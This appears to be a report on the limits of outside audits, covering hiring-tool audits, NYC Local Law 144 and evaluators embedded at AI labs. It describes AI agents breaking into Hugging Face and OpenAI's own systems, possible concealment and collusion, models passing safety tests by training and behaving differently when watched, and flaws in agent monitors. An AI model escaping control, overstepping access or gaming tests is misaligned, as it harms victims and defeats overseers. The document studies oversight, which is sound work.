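A catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model can therefore escape its developer's control and break into another company without triggering the duty, as long as nobody is hurt and the damage doesn't exceed that amount. Only the fourth kind doesn't require actual harm, but it does require deceiving the developer, and a model can break into someone else's system without doing that.

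The high threshold keeps the state from receiving many minor reports, but it also excludes near misses, which are often the best warning of a serious accident. In this case OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, although SB 53 did not require it to. A lower threshold would have helped the state more than auditors, because incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The public gets only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

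Goyal and colleagues note that some federal legislation would require audits of frontier AI companies. That requirement alone would not help a third-party auditor, because a company could meet it by hiring a contractor. Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), reached the House in July 2026. Like every bill in the current Congress, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless enacted.

### Pooling requests for personal data

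Outsiders can also get data through Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets anyone ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The organisation has a month to reply, or up to three months if the request is complex. If it made an important decision about the person entirely by computer, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

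The EU's Court of Justice strengthened this right in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone company that had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person can see.

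People's right to request their own data applies to banks and employers as well as huge platforms, and they don't need to be vetted researchers to use it. But one person's file shows little about how a system treats people in general, so workers' groups have collected many files and compared them. Worker Info Exchange, a British non-profit, helps drivers for ride-hailing apps request and pool their data. Drivers working with the group took Uber and its rival Ola to court in the Netherlands. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the companies to hand over more information, including some about automated decisions on pay and the allocation of rides.

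Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford used pooled requests to audit Uber's pay in Britain, where the same right still applies after Brexit. They analysed about 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers for *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) and found that Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29% after it introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Like FairFare's drivers in Colorado, these drivers volunteered and may not be typical, but they had a legal right to their records.

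Pooling works best when each person has a long record, as drivers do. A rejected job applicant may have only one decision to share. Suppose a union wants to check a hiring tool for the five-point gap between men and women discussed earlier. It needs about 1,560 cases per group. If one in ten applicants agrees to file a request, and half of those get a usable reply, the union has to contact about 31,200 men and 31,200 women. The employer is unlikely to supply a list of applicants, so the union also has to find them itself.

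Companies have argued that people who request data for a campaign or a lawsuit are abusing the right. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that people need not give a reason, and that a request is valid even if its purpose is unrelated to data protection. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed letting organisations refuse or charge for requests from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A company could try to use that wording against drivers who want their records for an audit of their pay.

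## How the audited company narrows the questions

Few outside auditors have a legal right to the data they need, so most have to ask a private company for access to its system. The company can set conditions that limit which system the auditor examines, which questions they ask, which dates they cover, which materials they see, how long they have, and what they may say afterwards.

Each limit may be reasonable on its own, but the effects multiply. Suppose a vendor sells four hiring tools, and one of them discriminated during one month of the past year. An auditor who picks one tool and three months at random has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the right tool and a 1 in 4 chance of including the right month, so the audit has a 1 in 16 chance of covering the fault. If the company knows where the fault is and picks the tool and the months itself, the chance may be zero.

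Limits on materials and time make it harder for auditors to notice faults within the audit's scope, and limits on publication can keep everyone else from hearing about the faults auditors do find.

### HireVue: one assessment

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews and games. In 2020 it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, to audit its product for bias. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only the ready-made assessments for early-career applicants, including students recruited on campus. The software scored these applicants on eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability, and ranked them. The top-ranked applicants went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest.

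The audit left out HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes a particular employer cares about, such as sales. It also did not cover whether the eight scores predict how well someone does the job. ORCAA assessed accuracy by asking whether the software gave the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. If those reviewers mark down applicants with a regional accent, software that copies them will do the same, and this check will not reveal it.

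ORCAA read HireVue's documents and interviewed HireVue staff, a client, a researcher on AI fairness, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants about how the software might fail. It did not examine the code or the training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021).

This approach still turned up a problem. HireVue was setting aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little for the software to work with. The audit prompted an analysis, which showed that the rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority applicants more often gave very short answers. HireVue started scoring those answers automatically, and the gap closed. But ORCAA accepted HireVue's assurances about which repairs it had made without checking them.

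In a January 2021 press release announcing the results, HireVue (2021) accurately quoted the finding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and called the audited assessment "a representative use case". But ORCAA's report, dated four weeks earlier, warns that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business and that the audit was not comprehensive.

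VentureBeat pointed out that anyone who wanted to compare the two documents had to sign a legal agreement first. ORCAA did not offer its own copy of the report. In *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*, Appel (2021) directed readers of ORCAA's website to HireVue to download it. Liz O'Sullivan, then at the AI monitoring company Arthur, told The Markup that by turning a thoughtful analysis into marketing, HireVue was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field".

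HireVue replied that the report was available to the public and that the press release named the specific use. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said the company had been open to any type of audit, and that ORCAA had asked to concentrate on one use to keep the discussions concrete. A year later she told HR Brew (*What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?*, 2022) that ORCAA had requested several analyses of the data and models and had received everything it asked for.

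O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment, so the public has only the company's account of who chose the audit's limits. Part of that account matches ORCAA's report, in which ORCAA describes encouraging HireVue to pick a "challenging" use that would raise hard questions about fairness. Starting an audit with one difficult case is sensible, whoever proposed it. The press release is harder to defend, because ORCAA had already written that the case might not be representative.

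### pymetrics: the company's own test of fairness

The audit of pymetrics in the summer of 2020 went much deeper into the technology. The company asks applicants to play a set of games, and its models compare their play with that of an employer's best-performing staff. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe how a team from Northeastern University examined the source code and tried to get a biased model past the company's checks.

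Their contract allowed five questions:

- whether the code tested for bias in the way the company's documents described;
- whether the models used sex or race directly as an input;
- whether corrupted or manipulated training data could get a biased model past the tests;
- whether the company's procedures would catch human error or misconduct;
- whether assumptions in preparing the data, such as how to fill in missing values, could make the tests misleading.

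pymetrics passed. The auditors invented training data to represent a dishonest client, but every biased model they produced failed the company's tests. They did find that nothing in the software stopped an employee from releasing a model without testing it. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

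The auditors tested for bias using the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that American regulators use for hiring. Each group's pass rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The auditors agreed beforehand not to question this rule. A tool that accepts 50% of men and 45% of women, as in the earlier example, passes with a ratio of 0.90, even if thousands of test cases show that the gap is real.

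They also agreed not to examine combinations of sex and race. Suppose equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women apply, and a tool accepts 50% of each group except Black women, of whom it accepts 35%. Overall, it accepts 50% of men and 42.5% of women, a ratio of 0.85. It also accepts 50% of white applicants and 42.5% of Black applicants, which gives the same ratio. The tool passes the tests for sex and race, although it accepts Black women only 70% as often as each of the other groups.

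Wilson and colleagues explain that regulators do not treat such combinations as protected categories, and that a company which chose a less accurate model to equalise them might face a legal challenge. They add that pymetrics was interested in the subject. The legal risk is a fair reason for pymetrics not to adjust its models, but a weaker reason for the auditors not to measure the gap. However, a measured gap could also create the kind of legal risk that makes companies avoid audits.

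Other omissions reflected the limits of the auditors' expertise. They did not investigate whether the games predict job performance, which may matter to an applicant as much as bias does. Wilson told HR Brew that he did not feel qualified to investigate this because he is not a cognitive scientist. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) proposes auditing hiring tools to bring out their underlying assumptions, which neither the HireVue nor the pymetrics audit set out to do.

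One omission from the audit's scope also weakened its answer to a question it did cover. pymetrics tested its models on past players who had volunteered their sex and race, and the auditors could not determine whether these people resembled the applicants for a particular job. The auditors were partly reassured by the company's statement that it tests models again on real applicants after launch, but they had not audited those later tests.

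#### The dispute over independence

Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive. Their involvement and the company's funding of the study prompted the letter of protest mentioned at the beginning. *Who Audits the Auditors?* calls it an open letter but cites it as not yet published, and it seems never to have been published. The organisers of the conference that had accepted the paper, FAccT (2023), list a letter of concern to their executive committee as "on file".

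Three of the signatories, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), argue in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that the company defined the scope and so kept various scenarios out of the audit. They criticise the auditors for accepting the company's narrow definition of fairness. They also doubt that anyone would have submitted the audit paper if the results had contradicted the company's claims, and they note that pymetrics went on to advertise its product as "independently audited". In their view, disclosing the arrangement does not settle whether the research was independent. The three critics disclose a social tie to the founder of Parity, which they describe as a competitor of pymetrics.

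Wilson and colleagues had expected some of this. They write that the pymetrics employees contributed to the background, design and discussion of the paper, but did not write or change the audit's methods or results. The company paid the university rather than the auditors, and paid in full before it saw the findings, so payment could not depend on them. The auditors kept their tests secret from pymetrics. They feared that many people could not afford to do audits if only unpaid ones counted as objective.

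The contract also let the auditors publish unfavourable results, after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. pymetrics could review drafts, but the auditors had the final say. *Algorithm Audits*, a page on Wilson's website, provides the contract, the budget and the auditors' original report. The audit team wrote that report alone, and it is complete except for one section on the company's technology. The page also includes Wilson's agreement not to take a job with any competitor of pymetrics. The company required him to sign it before it would show him the code.

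These safeguards make it unlikely that pymetrics influenced the answers. They do much less to prevent it from influencing the questions, several of which the two sides had ruled out before testing began. Young and colleagues overstate the company's part in this, since the auditors left out some questions because they lacked the expertise. Their doubt about publication is also hard to test. The auditors had the right to publish negative findings on their own, but the audit produced few, and the two sides agreed to write the joint paper only after the audit had ended.

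### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They were second parties, although they took no fee and accepted only free computing credits.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions they agreed with OpenAI. The questions asked:

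- which models took part;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the nature of the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI asked for the last of these. The other six closely resemble questions METR had proposed for such investigations in an earlier post. But the agreement did not cover three topics from that post: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

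The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI for much of the information it needs to judge the company, as opposed to the agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's own report showed that its monitoring was inadequate. So the company did not keep everything embarrassing to itself, but the investigators did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

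OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. Forlini gives it as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the material the investigators read came from those days. OpenAI has said that related behaviour had appeared in training since May and that agents compromised its own infrastructure after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither. Hugging Face's account and the agents' records support 13 July as the end of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also gave a reason for the start date, but the agreement did not allow the investigators to check it.

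#### Where OpenAI gave more than it had promised

The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, from 29 to 31 July. In their first draft they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and the company invited them back for two days in early August. In their second draft they pointed out that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back again in mid-August and supplied much more data.

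During the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, chosen by a simpler and broader search, and had checked that these covered the vast majority of the relevant activity. If the work had ended after two days, they would have seen only the first set, which favoured the most obvious cases.

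OpenAI also shared the agents' unedited reasoning, made nine researchers available for detailed conversations, and raised the investigators' limit for analysis with its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. No outsider could have got any of this by testing the public product. Wijk and colleagues write that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents.

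Six days was still very short. Each of the three investigators would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a person would need roughly 50 hours to read one million. The investigators therefore left much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they describe as significantly worse than a human researcher's. The investigators also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

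#### What the investigators could publish

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from the report. Citing intellectual property, it also let them quote no more than thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. Their private report to the company had contained more than 100, so they paraphrased some in the public version. The paraphrases may be accurate, but readers have to trust the investigators' reading of text that the investigators themselves sometimes found obscure.

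The published report opens by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is useful because readers of a redacted report usually can't tell whether the missing parts matter. It depends on the auditor being free to say when something important has been removed.

OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidential information, and the three investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They admit in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a report that embarrassed OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They write that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

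The admission is to their credit, and few auditors make one. An auditor can point to a redaction, but readers can't tell which passages were softened to protect future access. No contract could remove this pressure as long as companies decide which auditors to invite next.

### Who decides the limits

The table compares the three audits.

| Limit | HireVue, by ORCAA | pymetrics, by Wilson and colleagues | OpenAI, by METR and Redwood |
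|---|---|---|---|
| System | Ready-made assessments for early-career applicants | The standard game-based screening product | The agents involved in one incident |
| Questions | Fairness and bias, but not whether scores predict job performance | Five, based on the company's own definition of fairness | Seven, none about safeguards, OpenAI's investigation or its remedies |
| Dates | The product as it was in spring 2020 | The product as it was in summer 2020 | 26 June to 13 July 2026 |
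| Materials | Documents and interviews | Source code, internal documents and data from one complete project | About 1,300 transcripts and talks with nine researchers |
| Time | Work spread over two months | About three months | Six days on site, after a plan for two |
| Publication | Report available from HireVue after signing a legal agreement | 30-day delay, with the final say left to the auditors | OpenAI could redact non-public information and allowed thirty raw excerpts |

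OpenAI was generous with time and materials, but the questions and dates did not change. pymetrics likewise opened its code to auditors who had agreed not to challenge its definition of fairness. Better access makes the answers to the agreed questions more reliable, but it does not answer the questions that the agreement leaves out, and a reader impressed by 1,300 transcripts may overlook those.

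A company can have good reasons for a narrow audit. Wilson and colleagues argue that it is hard to say what an audit is for without agreed criteria, and they credit much of their success to pymetrics having already written down practices that an outsider could check. The investigators at OpenAI could hardly have answered twenty questions in six days. A narrow audit misleads people mainly when someone draws a broad conclusion from it, as HireVue did when it described one assessment as representative.

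Auditors can refuse terms they dislike. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies insisted on reviewing her findings before publication. But a company can then look for someone less demanding or decide to have no audit. Chowdhury said that plenty of people were willing to call something an audit and collect the money. O'Neil said the most common reason she lost work was that companies feared what she might find, and that fear is likely to grow with the scope of the audit.

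Auditors who accept limits can at least record who asked for each one. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI chose the dates and added the seventh question. Wilson and colleagues separate what they had agreed not to question from what they lacked the skill to examine. ORCAA's report on HireVue explains what the audit left out but is less clear about who decided, so outsiders could not settle the argument about the audit's scope.

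Ryan Carrier, who runs ForHumanity, an organisation that trains AI auditors, wants neither the company nor the auditor to choose the questions. He told HR Brew that the HireVue and pymetrics reports were "a consulting gig" rather than audits, and that a real audit needs independent standards, certified auditors and no feedback loop to the company. Such standards would stop a company from choosing its own questions, but an auditor who followed them would still miss whatever the standards left out.

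## How a law can narrow the audit: New York City's hiring rule

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, employers have needed a yearly "bias audit" for certain hiring tools. The city sets the minimum that the auditor must calculate, so companies can no longer negotiate it with their auditors. But that minimum is very small, and employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

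### Who needs an audit

The duty falls on employers and employment agencies that screen people for jobs or promotions in the city, not on the vendors that build the software, many of which are outside the city's jurisdiction. The law covers tools that use statistics, machine learning or AI to produce a score, ranking or recommendation that will "substantially assist or replace" human judgement.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its April 2023 rules. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same software and each gives its score 40% of the weight. The first splits the rest between a recruiter's opinion (35%) and a written test (25%), so it needs an audit.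 The second gives the other 60% to a recruiter's opinion, so it needs no audit unless it uses the score to overrule the recruiter.

The auditor must not have been involved in developing, selling or using the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The employer or vendor can still pay for the audit, so this "independent auditor" is usually a second party. Cen and Alur point out that the rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect.

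Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice. These applicants can ask for another selection process, but the employer need not offer one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

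### What the impact ratio measures

The required result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. That is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, but the city sets no minimum, so the employer can publish the figure and keep using the tool. The rules also don't require a significance test. With only 100 people in each group, a tool that treated men and women equally would produce a gap this large by chance about one time in seven.

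The law is stricter than the pymetrics audit in one respect, because it requires ratios for combinations of sex and race. If a tool accepted 35% of Black women and 50% of everyone else, as in the earlier example, the employer would have to publish a ratio of 0.70 for Black women.

Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's worked example, the only ratio below 0.80 is 0.789, for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in that group, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90, so caution about very small groups is reasonable. But a percentage is a poor way to identify them. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 1,900, which is more than the 1,560 needed to detect a five-point gap. The employer must still publish the group's size and selection rate,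 so readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the same ratio for interviews is 0.25. The four researchers worked at Holistic AI, which sells these audits.

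The required ratios cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit can ignore age and disability. They also don't measure the tool's validity, meaning whether it picks people who can do the job. A tool that selected applicants by tossing a coin would have a ratio close to 1.00 for every large group. Partly for this reason, one commenter in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* warned that an audit of bias must consider validity.

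The ratio also does not show mistakes about individuals. If the software wrongly rejects ten qualified women and wrongly accepts ten unqualified women, the women's ratio stays the same. A woman who was wrongly rejected could not learn this from the published audit.

### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits in October and November 2023. They searched as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The research team verified 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

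The study cannot show how many of the others broke the law. An employer without a posted audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is not covered, or may be hiding a bad result. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". The students also did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. When the team wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

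The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in the sample had taken down a report with ratios below 0.80.

Selective publication could easily produce this contrast. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get a ratio below 0.80. If 40% of the employers with good results publish them, but only 2% of those with bad results do, the public sees 20 good audits and one bad one. Employers have a motive to withhold bad results, because the city's fines for daily violations come to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost more.

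### What auditors ran into

For the companion study, *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Several called the definition of a covered tool a loophole. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken it. In public comments, civil-society groups had asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", because employers could use them to exempt themselves.

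Auditors also struggled to get data. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor often holds the records, and confidentiality agreements between the two sometimes kept auditors from seeing them. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary and said the audit team had to be aggressive to get what it needed. A contract with the employer therefore did not guarantee access, which is consistent with what second-party auditors reported in the 2022 field scan.

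The same auditor warned that the rules include almost nothing about sampling, so a dishonest auditor could pick the rows of data that gave "stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city prohibits this. One client had no records of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, because half the population is. Some employers had another in-house department do the audit and called it independent.

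These accounts come from a small group, and some auditors with published reports declined to take part. The accounts show that the problems occurred, but not how often.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports they found contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Two of the six researchers worked at the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

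At least one impact ratio was below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. This is a share of audits, so it isn't directly comparable with the nine ratios out of 386. One audit can report 14 ratios for combinations of sex and race alone. If each ratio had an independent 5% chance of falling below 0.80, about half of such audits would contain at least one that did. The 53% therefore does not mean that half the tools are biased, particularly since ratios for small groups are erratic.

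Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the rules leave those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if everyone with missing data belonged to the same group. Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 27 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex.

| Assumption about the 50 applicants | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
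|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation, as the rules require | 27 of 100 (27%) | 0.90 |
| All women, none selected | 27 of 150 (18%) | 0.60 |
| All women, all selected | 77 of 150 (51%) | 1.71 |

By this method, 70% of the ratios they could test might really be below 0.80. That is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they resemble the known applicants, the share falls to 28%. An auditor could narrow the range by checking how many of the missing applicants the tool selected, but the law does not require this.

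Readers often could not tell whose applicants an audit described. The rule lets employers rely on data pooled from several users of the same tool, as long as they contribute any data of their own. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. These employers may set different cut-off scores, so a shared result may not show what happens to applicants at any one of them.

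An auditor who lacks enough real data can use "test data" instead, as 16% of the reports did. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. An audit of random scores will find little bias in a large enough sample, even if the tool is biased when used on real applicants.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, whose office checks how public bodies perform, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the reviewers' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

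The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, some involving doubts about auditors' independence and data. All 32 came from lists of employers that had published audits, so neither check covered companies that had published no audit, where the more serious violations are likely to be.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources made it rely on complaints. But few applicants can complain about a tool if nobody has told them the employer uses it. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the department has this power and rarely uses it.

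The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether audits are up to date, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to look for unreported violations or to find out why complaints are so rare. In January 2026 DLA Piper told employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. Law firms have a commercial reason to give such warnings, as do Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI, conducts these audits. The promised changes should help applicants who already suspect a violation, but would do little about employers that quietly decide they are exempt.

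### The case for a simple rule

One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the law was a "first pancake", which always turns out badly but makes the later ones better. The law's narrow scope also has practical benefits. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from a table of applicants and decisions, without the vendor's code or any expertise in psychology, which keeps the audit cheap and gives the vendor less reason to claim trade secrecy. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* supports this approach, because data mattered more than model access in its fairness audit.

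A fixed calculation also lets outsiders check the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues noticed tables in which the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. They could notice this only because the audits contained the counts. Nobody could have run such a check on HireVue's claim in 2021 that its assessments "work as advertised."

However, the results are less comparable than they should be. The city's definition always compares groups with the most selected group, so no ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the basis for comparison. Clearer instructions could fix this fault in the drafting or in the auditors' work, and it is not an argument against having a standard measure.

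The law also allows audits to cover more than it requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audits under the law that examined how the company managed the tool and assessed its risks. And the law may have changed some employers' behaviour, since one told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City.

### Drafting a better audit law

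A legislature copying this law would do better to settle who is covered before adding more tests. If employers could still decide whether they were covered, a more expensive and revealing audit would give them more reason to claim an exemption. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result. Both employers in the earlier example would then need an audit.

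Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and they want the regulator to keep all audits, including old ones, on a public website. If employers also had to register each tool they considered exempt and give a reason, outsiders could challenge that reason instead of guessing why there was no audit. The law would also need to require vendors to supply the data for audits. A city may lack the power to impose that requirement, but a state or national legislature could.

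Deciding what should happen after a bad result is harder. If the law bans tools below a certain ratio, employers and auditors have a stronger motive to manipulate the data. If it shields employers from lawsuits over the results they publish, more may publish, but rejected applicants lose a remedy. One compromise would protect an employer only if it has published the complete figures, and only for a short period while it fixes the tool.

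The impact ratio needs two inexpensive additions: results at the cut-off each employer actually uses, and a range that allows for missing data. It would work less well for disability, because many applicants will not disclose a disability and its effects vary so much from person to person. A paired test would suit disability better. An auditor could, for example, submit the same interview answers with and without a stammer and compare the scores, but this requires access to the working tool as well as a table of past decisions.

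## Evaluators working inside AI companies

A powerful language model could do serious damage while it is still inside the company that built it, unlike hiring software, which does harm through its decisions about applicants and whose audit can therefore wait until an employer uses it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, some with access close to an employee's. These evaluators are second parties, and the company decides whom to admit.

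### What tests before release miss

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, the tests covered deception, offensive hacking and the ability to work alone on long tasks. But in January 2025 METR argued that testing before release does not manage risk adequately, because a model can be dangerous before the public gets it.

A company might start using a new model to write its own software in February and release the model in June. An evaluator who gets the model three weeks before release learns nothing about the first three months of internal use, when the model could have sabotaged code or someone could have stolen its weights. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face from a testing environment.

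A finished model may also do well on safety tests because its training taught it to pass them. An evaluator with access to the training records can check what behaviour the company rewarded.

Other risks come from a company's procedures. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Customers don't use these monitoring systems, so no test of a released model would have found the flaws.

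For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies supplied their most capable internal models with the models' unedited reasoning, and explained how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company rather than a single model, and it plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for new releases. The companies still had to approve any non-public information METR disclosed.

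Embedded evaluators can examine more than outside evaluators can. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and question employees directly.

Working inside a company can also distort test results. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Embedded evaluators whom the model identifies as employees may therefore see slightly better behaviour than customers would, and should repeat some tests from an ordinary account.

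### From pledges to a deadline

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. To let outsiders verify a slowdown, he proposed that every leading company give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

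Six days later, Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

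On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are final, and some auditors may have to start without an agreed list of what to check.

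Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun admitting a team from METR. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, and says the agreements are part of how it is meeting its commitments under the Accord.

### What the agreements allow

Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Accenture and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio are also working with Anthropic as evaluators, and the company is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

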